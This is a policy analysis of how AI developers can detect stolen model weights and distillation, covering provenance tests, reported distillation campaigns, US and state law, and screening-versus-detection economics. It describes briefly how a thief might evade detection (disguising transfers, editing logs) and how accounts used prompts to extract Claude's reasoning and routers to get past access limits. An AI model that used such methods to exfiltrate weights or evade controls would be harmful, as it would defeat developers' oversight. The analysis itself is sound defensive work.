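RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights described 38 ways an attacker might get them, including bribery and physical break-ins. It advised developers to keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. This makes theft harder and suspicious access easier to spot in the logs. An unfamiliar entry at 3 am stands out if only eight of Marlow's employees can open the file, from two machines, but nobody will notice it if 40 can open the file from their own laptops.

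An access log records which account opened the weights file, when, and from which machine. Network records show how much data went out and where it went. The amount is a good clue because a model's answers take up far less space than its weights. If Marlow's customers receive 100 million tokens a day, or about 450 megabytes of text, and its weights fill one terabyte, the weights file is as large as about six years of answers.

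Marlow can therefore limit outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights without affecting its customers. Even with a limit of ten times the normal traffic, a thief using all the spare capacity would need about eight months to send the whole file, and the traffic would look strange from the first day. A thief might shrink the file first, so a careful developer would choose a lower limit. Anthropic introduced limits of this kind in May 2025.

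Network logs that show nothing suspicious are only weak evidence that nobody took the weights. Developers sometimes move weights between data centres, and a thief with the right permissions could pass off a theft as a routine transfer. Someone who carries the weights out on a disk doesn't use the network. An intruder with an administrator's powers could edit the logs, unless the developer keeps them on a separate system. Somebody also has to read the logs in time, and Google read them too late in Linwei Ding's case.

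### Comparing two files

If the suspect model's owner has published its weights, Marlow can compare the two files directly. An unchanged copy would match number for number. But most people who reuse a model train it further, which changes the weights, so Marlow needs to know how similar two models' weights could be by coincidence.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, found a way to work this out. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing elements called hidden units. Training starts from random weights, so the order of the units is arbitrary. The 500th unit in Marlow's model has no reason to resemble the 500th unit in a model that another company started from scratch, even if both companies used the same data. In a copy, the units normally keep their original order. Marlow could use this fact as follows:

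1. Measure how closely its own file matches the suspect file, unit by unit.
2. Shuffle the order of the units in its own file at random, and measure the match again.
3. Repeat the shuffling until it has 99 shuffled versions.
4. Rank the original and the 99 shuffled versions by how well they match the suspect.

If the models are unrelated, the original order has no advantage and is equally likely to finish in any of the 100 places, so it would come first only 1% of the time. If it does come first, the p-value is therefore 0.01. If 30 shuffled versions match better than the original, the p-value is 0.31, which is too high to support Marlow's claim of copying.

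If Marlow tests 1,000 published models and two of them are copies, about ten of the other 998 will have p-values of 0.01 or less by luck, so only two of the 12 models it flags will be copies. A p-value of 0.01 therefore does not mean that a suspect is 99% likely to be a copy. Marlow could get smaller p-values by using more shuffles, but this takes a lot of computing. To avoid this, Zhu and colleagues designed faster tests that replace the shuffling with a formula. For models that really were related, these tests gave p-values below about 1 in 10³⁰⁷, too small for the computer to store. With p-values that small, luck is not a concern even for someone who tests every model on the internet.

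The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design, and the tests detected all 69 related pairs. If the tests' assumptions hold, the p-values are exact, so the tester sets the false positive rate by choosing the threshold. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and compared them at four stages of training with four versions of the test. The lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027. One that low is unremarkable among 16, but a developer who used the 5% threshold common in science would have made a false accusation.

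The exact p-values depend on nobody having disguised the copy. Zhu and colleagues built another test that withstands several kinds of disguise and can compare models with different designs. It has no guaranteed error rate, but its results for the 141 unrelated pairs were distributed much like true p-values.

Heavy retraining can also weaken the signal. *AttnDiff* (2026) compares Meta's Llama 2 with models that other developers made from it. On two weight-based measures, lightly retrained descendants scored almost 1.0, while two that had been trained on hundreds of billions more tokens scored only about 0.5. A developer who treated anything below 0.9 as unrelated would have missed both. Yet Zhu and colleagues' tests identified the same two models as relatives of Llama 2 with p-values close to zero. A score of 0.5 can be very strong evidence if unrelated models score near zero. Retraining on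 this scale is also expensive, which reduces what a thief saves by stealing.

Some newer methods reduce each model to a short fingerprint that is quick to compare. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises each model in eight numbers, which describe how one set of weights is structured at different depths of the model. The method separated related from unrelated models perfectly in a test of 29 pairs. In a larger test of 120 pairs from 25 models, it detected 90% of the related pairs and wrongly matched four of the 90 unrelated pairs (4.4%). Unrelated models are more likely to match by chance on eight numbers than on billions, so a fingerprint like this is better for choosing which models to examine than for accusing anyone of copying.

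Even a conclusive match doesn't prove theft. In January 2024 a model called Miqu-70B appeared online, and the French company Mistral confirmed that it was one of its own models, leaked. Zhu and colleagues' test shows that Miqu derives from Llama 2, but Meta had published Llama 2 for others to build on, so the match doesn't suggest that Mistral stole anything. Likewise, if Marlow and its competitor started from the same open-weight model, their models would match even if neither company had taken anything from the other.

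### Comparing answers

A thief who wants to make money from a stolen model may prefer to keep the weights private and sell the model's answers over the internet. Marlow then has no second set of weights to compare with its own and can only examine the suspected copy by asking it questions.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent models short random prompts and recorded the first token of each reply. They counted how often the suspect model's token matched that of its supposed parent, and how often it matched those of control models known to be unrelated. They called the suspect a derivative only if it matched the parent significantly more often than it matched any control. For example, the suspect might match Marlow's model on 400 prompts out of 1,000 and the closest control on 300. If the suspect were no closer to Marlow's model than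 to that control, a gap this large would arise about once in 700,000 tries.

With 3,000 prompts per model, the method found 80–90% of the derivatives among more than 600 models, and 90–95% of its positive results were correct. On the more varied of two collections of models, going from 500 prompts to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77%, but the share of positive results that were correct fell from 95% to 92%. With more data, the test began to pick up slight resemblances unrelated to copying. The choice of control models mattered much more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls on that collection, fewer than 10% of the positive results were correct. A medical model, for instance, will look suspiciously like another medical model if all the controls are general chatbots.

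A small p-value in this test makes chance an unlikely explanation for the resemblance, but it doesn't rule out other explanations. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared the most likely next words of 32 models whose history is public. The average similarity was 0.22 for pairs with no known relationship, 0.39 for fine-tuned models and their parents, and 0.48 for models that shared all their training data but no weights. The last two groups had only three pairs each, so their order may not hold up. Still, if Marlow's competitor trained on the same data, its model could easily resemble Marlow's as much as a stolen copy would.

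One way around this problem is to look for quirks that are unlikely to come from the training data. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, used a computer search to find about 300 odd prompts for each model they wanted to protect. Each prompt left the model nearly undecided between two particular words, with a slight preference for one. A copy tends to keep these preferences, while an unrelated model is unlikely to share most of them. The researchers tested this on five original models and 693 versions that other people had retrained or compressed. Using only the models' answers, they detected between 81% and 98% of these versions, depending on the original model and the kind of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Most of the versions they missed had changed so much that they also did considerably worse on standard tests.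 However, the unrelated models all came from different families, so the false positive rate may be higher for two models trained on the same data.

Marlow also has the only record of the order of its model's training data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of record to test for copying, because language models memorize recent training examples better than early ones. If the suspect model predicts Marlow's late examples better than its early ones, it was probably derived from Marlow's model. A competitor that used exactly the same texts would have shuffled them differently, so its model would not show this pattern. Because the order was random, the p-value is exact, as it is for the shuffled hidden units.

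Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models. In all but six cases, the p-value was no higher than about 1 in 100 million. The test works best if the suspect service reveals the probability its model assigns to each word. Many commercial services don't, in which case Marlow would have to estimate the probabilities from many answers. Another version of their test needs only a few hundred tokens of text from the suspect, but Marlow would have to repeat the last part of its own training several times, with the data in a different order each time.

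| Test | What the developer needs | Tested on | Derivatives detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 210 pairs of models | All 69 | Equal to the chosen threshold |
| He and colleagues | Both sets of weights | 120 pairs of models | 90% | 4.4% |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers, and good control models | Over 600 models | 80–90% | 5–10% of accusations wrong |
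| Hu and colleagues | Answers | 693 altered models | 81–98% | At most 1.5% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Word probabilities, and its own training order | Over 40 fine-tuned models | All but six, at about 1 in 100 million | Equal to the chosen threshold |

These rates come from experiments in which a large share of the models were derivatives, but stolen copies are probably rare in practice. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a very cheap test that identifies a model from the distribution of its one-token answers. On 165 models available through a commercial service, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that it could be set to miss 7.3% of true matches and accept 7.3% of false ones. If Marlow used a test with these error rates on 1,000 online services, five of which ran stolen copies, it would catch four or five of them and also flag about 73 innocent services. Marlow could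 then run a stronger test on those 77 or so services before contacting a lawyer.

Marlow can only test a service that it can reach. If an intelligence agency stole the weights and used them in secret, no test would find the copy unless some of the text it generated became public.

### When a competitor trains on the answers

Distillation, in which a competitor trains a new model on the answers of Marlow's model, leaves much less evidence. The weights never leave Marlow's computers, so its logs contain no record of a theft. If the new model started from random weights, Zhu and colleagues' tests would correctly classify the two sets of weights as independent. Marlow has to rely mainly on its customer records for evidence.

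In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, so a single account may have looked like an ordinary busy customer. Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure, and reports from other firms in the industry, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. The requests were also unusually numerous and concentrated on particular skills.

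Anthropic's later accusations involved larger numbers. In a letter to two senators in June, it said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers misuse that the company had disrupted since December 2025. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives the report's new figure for Alibaba, more than 151 million exchanges through about 3,500 accounts between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The 3,500 accounts all used the same fixed prompt, designed to make Claude reveal its reasoning, so Anthropic concluded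 that they were part of a single coordinated effort.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. This is distillation only if the company also trains on the answers, but it would be easier for outsiders to check. A customer could use a test like the one in *One Token Is Enough*, which found one company's flagship model indistinguishable from an open-weight Qwen model. The test would work only if the company passed the test questions on to Claude too.

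The three companies accused in February had not replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba did not respond in June to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, as saying that distillation is a common technique and that Anthropic wants to hold back Chinese competitors.

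The FBI and two other American security agencies accused six Chinese developers of systematically extracting capabilities from American models. In September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. It said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The ministry is right that distillation is common, and Anthropic agrees that developers routinely distil their own models, but this doesn't answer the more specific accusation about fraudulent accounts.

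### The House report

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into Chinese AI models. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy. Anysphere, for example, built its main coding model on one from Moonshot, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

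The report makes 12 recommendations. The committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and federal contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose more sharing of threat information, penalties for illicit extraction, and support for American open-weight models that could compete on price.

Enforcing a ban would require knowing which products contain a Chinese model, but the committees point out that companies can download a model, adapt it and rename it. Provenance tests could help, because an inspector who has both sets of weights can find out whether an American product derives from one of Moonshot's models. The same tests can't show whether Moonshot trained its model on Claude's answers.

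The conclusion about China's progress is therefore harder to support than the finding that developers collected answers through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic can count the exchanges, but it can't see how the companies used them. A company might have used 16 million answers to train its best model, to test it, or in an experiment that failed. To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model with and without the answers, and only the accused companies have the materials to do that. Resemblance between the models proves little, because people post Claude's answers online, where any developer may collect them.

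A developer can make copying easier to prove by marking its model's answers in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes slight changes to a model's choice of words that a reader would not notice, but that another model picks up if it trains on enough of the text. A statistical test can then check a suspect model for the pattern. The researchers tried this on school mathematics problems, in 100 cases with marked answers and 100 without. The 100 unmarked cases are too few to confirm a false positive rate much below 1%, though the theory behind the test sets a limit on the rate. A developer would also have to show that the suspect model did not pick up the marked text from public websites.

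Developers can try to stop distillation while it is happening, but this brings back the problem of false positives. Anthropic now asks for more verification from types of account it considers risky, including education, research and start-up accounts. Many of the people affected will be honest students and founders.

### Is distillation unlawful?

Copying another company's model through its answers breaks the main American developers' terms of use, as The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* points out. Anthropic could in principle sue for breach of contract, but it would first have to identify who was behind thousands of false accounts and then get a Chinese company to obey an American court.

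Other laws apply less well. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so most of a chatbot's answers probably have no copyright owner. Trade secret law protects information that a company keeps secret, and Anthropic sells its answers to the public. The company might have a stronger trade secret claim over the hidden reasoning that the Alibaba-linked accounts allegedly tried to extract. Using false identities to get round a block might also count as fraud or unauthorised computer access, whatever the user does with the answers.

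Music publishers are suing Anthropic for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, and Anthropic argues that this was fair use. That defence makes it hard for the company to argue that learning from its own work is theft, although opening fraudulent accounts to do so is different from reading published lyrics.

The congressional committees think distillation can be legitimate but raises serious concerns if it involves fraudulent accounts, proxy networks or a breach of terms, according to Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*. In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill that would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract capabilities, and to consider sanctions against them. The Select Committee on China separately urged the Commerce Department to treat extraction as industrial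 espionage. Supporters of these proposals apparently don't think existing law is enough.

Sanctions would need less proof than a criminal trial. The government can put a company on the Entity List without convincing a jury, so it can act when the evidence is mostly internet addresses and account records. The lower standard of proof also raises the risk of punishing the wrong company, because an outsider using rented servers could leave similar traces.

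### When a developer must report a theft

If Marlow discovers that somebody has stolen its weights, it may not have to report the theft under either of the two main state laws on frontier models. In New York, theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* explains. California's law has the same threshold.

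| | New York, from 1 January 2027 | California, since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When theft of weights is reportable | If it results in death or bodily injury | If it results in death or bodily injury |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Who receives the report | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Office of Emergency Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

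The duty covers every developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, so it covers Marlow, even though Marlow is too small to have to disclose its owners. New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

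If a thief copies Marlow's weights and does nothing with them for a year, Marlow has nothing to report under these rules. If the thief then uses the model to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies, Marlow must report the theft, but only once it has reason to connect the attack with its model. Marlow might never find out if the thief runs the model privately.

Both laws also require a report if a catastrophic risk materialises. This covers certain incidents in which a model materially contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. If an attack using a stolen model cost banks $900 million and injured nobody, it would fall below both thresholds. An early, broader version of New York's bill covered thefts that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet.

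Under the higher threshold, developers don't have to report every suspicious login, and officials don't have to read those reports. But outright theft of a frontier model's weights is probably rare, so requiring developers to report every confirmed case would create very little paperwork. It would also give the authorities a chance to warn likely targets before anyone used the stolen model. New York's public-records exemption for incident reports would keep the developer's weaknesses private.

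Large frontier developers must also publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft by outsiders and by their own staff, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Neither state requires developers to report distillation alone, because it does not involve direct access to the weights. Anthropic's disclosures about Chinese developers were therefore voluntary. From 2028, New York's office will send the governor and legislative leaders an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary will omit thefts that have not yet hurt anyone unless developers choose to report them.

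## When should the check come before the transfer, and when after?

Economists have studied a version of this question for accidents. A government can make a factory meet safety rules before it opens, or let it open and make the owner pay if something goes wrong. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a journal in 1984) lists four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the danger, whether the person who causes harm can pay for it, whether that person can escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

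### Shavell's four factors

Officials should usually wait until harm has occurred before acting if private parties know much more about the danger than officials do. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) gives the example of an exposed live wire. Officials may have no idea how likely anyone is to step on it, so they can't work out a sensible fine for leaving it there. Once somebody has stepped on it, officials can see the harm. But if officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users don't, a ban in advance makes more sense, unless officials can warn the users.

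When Tessel buys the camera maker Larkspur, Tessel's shareholder knows what it plans to do with the designs, and CFIUS can only guess. But an intelligence agency may know that the shareholder supplies a foreign army, while Larkspur's owners don't. If that evidence is classified, officials can't simply share it with Larkspur and let the company decide whether to sell.

The second factor, ability to pay, matters most when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose that Marlow, the 60-person AI developer, could save $5 million by guarding its weights badly, but that doing so would create a 1% chance of a theft that does $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, so Marlow ought to spend the $5 million. If it has to pay only after a harmful theft, the threat of paying outweighs the saving only if Marlow has more than $500 million to lose, because 1% of $500 million is $5 million. A guaranteed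 fine for bad security would outweigh the saving at slightly more than $5 million, which Marlow can probably pay.

Lawyers call people "judgment-proof" if they lack the assets to compensate their victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, in a discussion of frontier AI, that large firms can be judgment-proof too. Studies of environmental damage have found strong evidence that being judgment-proof affects behaviour.

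A threat of punishment is also weak if the wrongdoer is hard to find or out of reach. Shavell suggests that if the police would struggle to catch people who pollute a reservoir, putting a fence round it may be the best answer. A person who runs a copied model in private may be just as hard to catch, and a foreign intelligence service won't pay damages however good the evidence is. Refusing such buyers before the transfer blocks their access, as the fence does, but it doesn't stop people who find a way around the refusal.

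A fence is cheaper than a permanent police patrol, but preventing bad driving by putting an officer in every car would be, as Shavell says, absurdly expensive. Reviewing new owners of a dozen AI developers is more like the fence, and checking every user of a popular chatbot is more like the officer in every car. Shavell (2012) adds that a rule is cheaper to enforce if courts apply it only after harm has occurred, because they then have fewer cases. They can also examine each one more closely.

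Governments can also punish a dangerous act as soon as they discover it, before it causes harm. An inspector, for example, can fine a hotel for having no sprinklers even if there has been no fire. Most later detection in technology cases works this way. When Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty over his chip exports, prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone had used the chips to hurt somebody. New York's reporting rule for stolen model weights lacks this advantage because it requires a report only after a death or injury.

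Shavell's theory fits a careless developer better than a spy. It assumes that people weigh the cost of precautions against the chance of having to pay, and a government that wants a weapon may not care about either.

### Why use both?

A second paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts some of this into equations. Let *x* be what a firm spends on safety, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, which falls as spending rises, and *h* the harm an accident would do. Society is best off if the firm chooses the *x* that makes this total as small as possible:

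*x* + *p*(*x*)*h*

But the firm might escape a lawsuit, and it can't pay more than it owns. If *c* is the chance that victims sue and *y* is the firm's assets, the firm will instead minimise:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *c* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

A firm with $500 million in assets and a 50% chance of being sued would treat a $10 billion accident as if it cost $250 million, and would spend too little on safety.

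In the model, a regulator who sets the spending directly knows how much harm firms would do on average but can't tell them apart, so the regulator sets the same standard for every firm. The safest firms then spend too much and the most dangerous ones too little.

Shavell found that it is often best to combine a regulatory standard with the threat of lawsuits. If the threat is strong enough to make the more dangerous firms exceed the standard, the regulator can set the standard lower than it would otherwise, which spares the safer firms some expense. If the threat is very weak, it adds nothing, and the regulator should set the standard as high as it would without lawsuits. If every firm that caused harm would be sued and could pay in full, no standard would be necessary.

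Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also concluded that governments should often combine liability after the event (ex post) with a safety standard set before it (ex ante), and set the standard lower than if they used it alone. Their argument works even if every firm can pay damages and every victim sues, because a firm still has to guess how much care a court will consider adequate.

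That uncertainty affects the firm in two ways. The court might not hold it liable, so it expects to pay for only part of the harm and has less reason to be careful. But each extra precaution makes the court less likely to hold it liable, which gives the firm a reason to take more care than necessary. In the equations of the 1987 version by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, the first effect is larger if the firm is very unsure what the court will decide, so the firm takes too little care. A minimum standard can correct this. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment with the same title, completed the argument by adding a mild assumption.

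The 1987 version uses genetic engineering as an example of a technology for which nobody could yet be sure how much care the law required. AI developers now face similar uncertainty, since courts have had little chance to decide how well a company must guard its weights. A basic security standard could therefore be useful even for a developer rich enough to pay for any harm.

This research is also relevant to the CFIUS safe harbour. A government can screen more lightly if it can act later on what it missed. When it promises not to review a cleared deal again, it gives up part of that power, so its first decision has to be more reliable.

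### A rule for adding screening

The same reasoning leads to a simple test of whether screening is worth adding to whatever later detection already exists. It needs eight quantities:

- *q* is the share of buyers who are harmful, the base rate that the earlier formula called *p*.
- *s* is the share of harmful buyers that screening stops.
- *f* is the share of harmless buyers that it stops.
- *L* is the harm from one bad transfer.
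- *B* is the value of one harmless deal.
- *k* is the cost of screening one case.
- *d* is the chance that someone detects a bad transfer in time to do something about it.
- *r* is the share of the harm that the authorities can then reverse or prevent.

Without screening, a harmful buyer does *L* of harm, less the part *d* × *r* that later detection saves on average. Screening prevents the remainder for the harmful buyers it stops. Against this, it destroys the value of some harmless deals and costs *k* every time. Screening therefore pays if:

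*q* × *s* × *L* × (1 − *d* × *r*) > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *B* + *k*

Suppose 1,000 buyers apply and 20 of them (2%) are harmful. Screening stops 16 of the harmful buyers (80%) and 49 of the 980 harmless ones (5%). If a harmless deal is worth $200 million, the 49 lost deals cost $9.8 billion. Reviewing 1,000 cases at $1 million each adds $1 billion, for a total of $10.8 billion. If later detection is useless, screening pays only if the 16 transfers it prevents would have done more than $675 million of harm each, on average.

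If each bad transfer would have done $10 billion of harm, screening prevents $160 billion of it at the same cost of $10.8 billion. Screening would then waste money only if later detection could remove more than about 93% of the harm by itself. To do that, investigators would have to catch about 97% of bad transfers in time and reverse about 97% of the harm from each.

All these values are made up, so the table shows which of them matter. It gives the harm per transfer above which screening is worthwhile, still assuming that later detection is useless.

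| Share of buyers who are harmful | 1% of harmless buyers stopped | 5% stopped | 10% stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $750 million | $2.7 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 2% | $185 million | $675 million | $1.3 billion |
| 10% | $35 million | $125 million | $240 million |

The possible harm at which advance screening becomes worthwhile differs by a factor of about 150 between the most and least favorable cases. If officials can separate buyers into one group in which 10% are harmful and another in which 0.5% are, they could sensibly screen the first group in advance when the possible harm is at least $125 million, and rely on later detection for the second unless the possible harm is in the billions.

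CFIUS's record gives some idea of *f*. Of about 274 deals in 2025, seven failed because of security concerns and the President prohibited two more. Even if all nine buyers were harmless, they would account for only slightly more than 3% of the deals. But *f* should also include harmless buyers who never apply. Eichenauer and Wang estimated an 11.7% drop in deals. If all the buyers who stayed away were harmless, the $675 million threshold would rise to about $1.5 billion.

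*B* is easy to overstate because it is the value lost when a deal fails, which is usually much less than the price. If Tessel would pay $500 million for Larkspur, and an American company would pay $480 million and make equally good use of it, blocking Tessel might destroy very little value. If *B* is $20 million, the threshold falls to about $124 million.

For a leading AI developer, though, the value of a harmless deal (*B*) might be very large. Suppose a bad owner would do $50 billion of harm, 1% of buyers are bad, and each review costs $10 million. Screening that stops 80% of bad buyers and 5% of good ones still pays if a harmless deal is worth $2 billion, unless later detection removes more than about 73% of the harm. If a harmless deal is worth $10 billion, screening costs more than it saves, even without later detection. Great danger alone therefore doesn't justify a review, because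 the companies whose technology could do the most harm may also lose the most when a good investor goes away.

Because *d* and *r* are multiplied, a high value of one can't make up for a very low value of the other. If the authorities can reverse only 5% of the harm from copied weights, doubling their chance of detecting the copy from 50% to 100% raises the threshold for screening only from about $692 million to $711 million. A perfect provenance test would therefore hardly change the decision unless it also helped limit the damage or deterred future thefts.

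### What the rule leaves out

Deterrence is the biggest omission. If fear of prison deters half of the harmful buyers, the base rate falls from 2% to 1%, and the harm needed to justify screening roughly doubles to $1.4 billion. Detection after the transfer can therefore reduce the need for screening even when it recovers nothing. Screening also deters harmful buyers, and those it deters count toward *s*.

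The rule also assumes that a harmful buyer gives up after a refusal, but some will try another route. Suppose later detection removes half the harm from an open purchase, because the buyer's identity is known, but only a tenth of the harm from a theft. A refused buyer who then steals the technology does nearly twice as much damage as one who was allowed to buy it. If more than about 56% of harmful buyers stole it after being refused, screening would increase the total harm, even before counting the lost deals.

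Nobody knows what percentage of buyers get around restrictions, but AI companies have seen it happen. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese firms were using "third-party routers" to get past its access limits, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the distillation campaigns American agencies described in September involved Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Reviewing acquisitions of AI developers wouldn't have stopped any of this.

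The most capable buyers may also be able to steal the weights themselves. Newsit's *OpenAI και Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below the third of five security levels on a scale designed by RAND. At that level they can repel ordinary attacks but remain exposed to espionage by technically advanced states. A refusal would hinder a private company more than it would a government with a good intelligence service, so screening will do little against such governments unless developers improve their security.

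The rule also assumes that the agency's error rates are fixed. In practice, officials have to guess most of the eight values, and one bad guess can affect every case they decide. If buyers learn to hide their owners and *s* is really 40%, the $675 million threshold doubles. Officials also have lopsided incentives, since newspapers will cover a purchase that leads to a disaster but will seldom hear about a harmless buyer who was turned away. An agency that fears blame may exaggerate *L* and let *f* rise. One that wants favours from companies may refuse buyers for reasons unrelated to danger.

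### How soon is soon enough?

Whether misappropriation is discovered in time depends on how quickly the new holder can do harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has quantified this for nuclear material. It starts with a "significant quantity", roughly the smallest amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235. The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

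| Starting material | Estimated conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days |
| Unused compounds and mixtures of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched or natural uranium, and thorium | 3–12 months |

These estimates are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the country has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made all the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They leave out the time needed to move the material and assemble the weapon.

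*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the IAEA's guidance that the time allowed for detection should roughly match the conversion time, which is the time needed to turn nuclear material into weapon components. The agency may accept a longer delay in a country where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Inspectors who check a store of plutonium metal once a year could detect every theft but find some of them about 50 weeks too late.

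No agency appears to have set a conversion time for model weights. On the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions, the thief would already have the chips and working software, so loading the file and starting the model might take only a few hours. A thief who had to rent chips and write the software might need days or weeks. Safeguards on the developer's own servers wouldn't delay the thief, because the stolen copy would run elsewhere. These are rough guesses, but even the longest of these times is far shorter than the 19 months that passed before Google found Linwei Ding's first upload.

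Investigators would have more time if camera designs were stolen. A buyer who took Larkspur's designs would still have to equip a factory, find suppliers and learn to make the sensors reliably. If that took two years and investigators discovered the theft after six months, governments could still impose export controls on the machines and parts the factory needed. The rule's *d* × *r* might then be large enough to justify lighter screening.

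With weights, the best chance of timely detection comes before the copy is complete. The IAEA distinguishes abrupt diversion, in which someone takes a significant quantity at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts add up. A limit on outgoing data turns the first kind of theft into the second. In the earlier example, a thief who used all of Marlow's spare capacity would need about eight months to send the file. If Marlow reads its logs every week, it has more than 30 chances to notice the theft before the thief has the whole model.

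Detection after that can still reduce some of the harm, because the thief has yet to use the model to do damage. Someone who plans to attack banks with a stolen model must first find flaws in the banks' software. If Marlow reports the theft promptly, banks can look for the same flaws and repair them, perhaps with the help of Marlow's own copy of the model. This makes *r* higher than it would be if recovering the file were the only remedy. But the benefit depends on speed, and it would be small for misuse that defenders can't prepare for.

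### The case for screening first

The best argument for screening first is that some transfers can't be undone, and the people who cause the harm may be unable to pay for it or beyond the reach of any court. In such cases, three of Shavell's four factors favour prevention, or at least don't count against it. Officials also have more leverage before the sale, when they can tell an honest seller to wait.

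Legal scholars make a similar argument about AI in general. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites Matthew Scherer, who argued that limiting the harm an AI system does is hard once the system exists, but regulating its development beforehand is no harder than usual. The same source summarises the view that rules made in advance can prevent harm to many people, while a lawsuit can often only compensate them.

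A critic could object that almost any knowledge is permanent once it has spread, so a government that screened every permanent transfer would have to review job changes and academic papers. Supporters can avoid this problem by limiting screening to a few transfers that would hand over a complete and dangerous capability, such as control of a leading developer or a full copy of its weights. With only a handful of cases a year, officials could spend much more than $1 million on each and still spend little in total. More careful reviews might reduce *f*, which, judging by the table, would be worth the money.

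The harder objection is that officials can't foresee which buyers will turn out to be harmful. But they can check some things without predicting anyone's intentions, such as whether a buyer has competent security staff and whether it has hidden its owners before. Shavell observed that safety regulators tend to focus on what is easy to judge and verify, such as whether a hotel has sprinklers, and leave alone details like the amount of wood in its basement. A review of AI buyers could likewise require, for example, that a buyer have a secure system for storing weights in place before the transfer. This would help against careless buyers, but a well-funded malicious buyer could meet every such requirement.

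### The case for detection first

The known losses are one argument for putting detection first. Ding's theft, the leak of Mistral's model and the fraudulent accounts at Anthropic all bypassed any review of buyers. Access logs, limits on outgoing data and provenance tests apply to thieves as well as customers, and to American owners as well as foreign ones. They also interfere with few honest buyers. But the known losses are a biased sample, because they exclude harmful purchases that CFIUS prevented.

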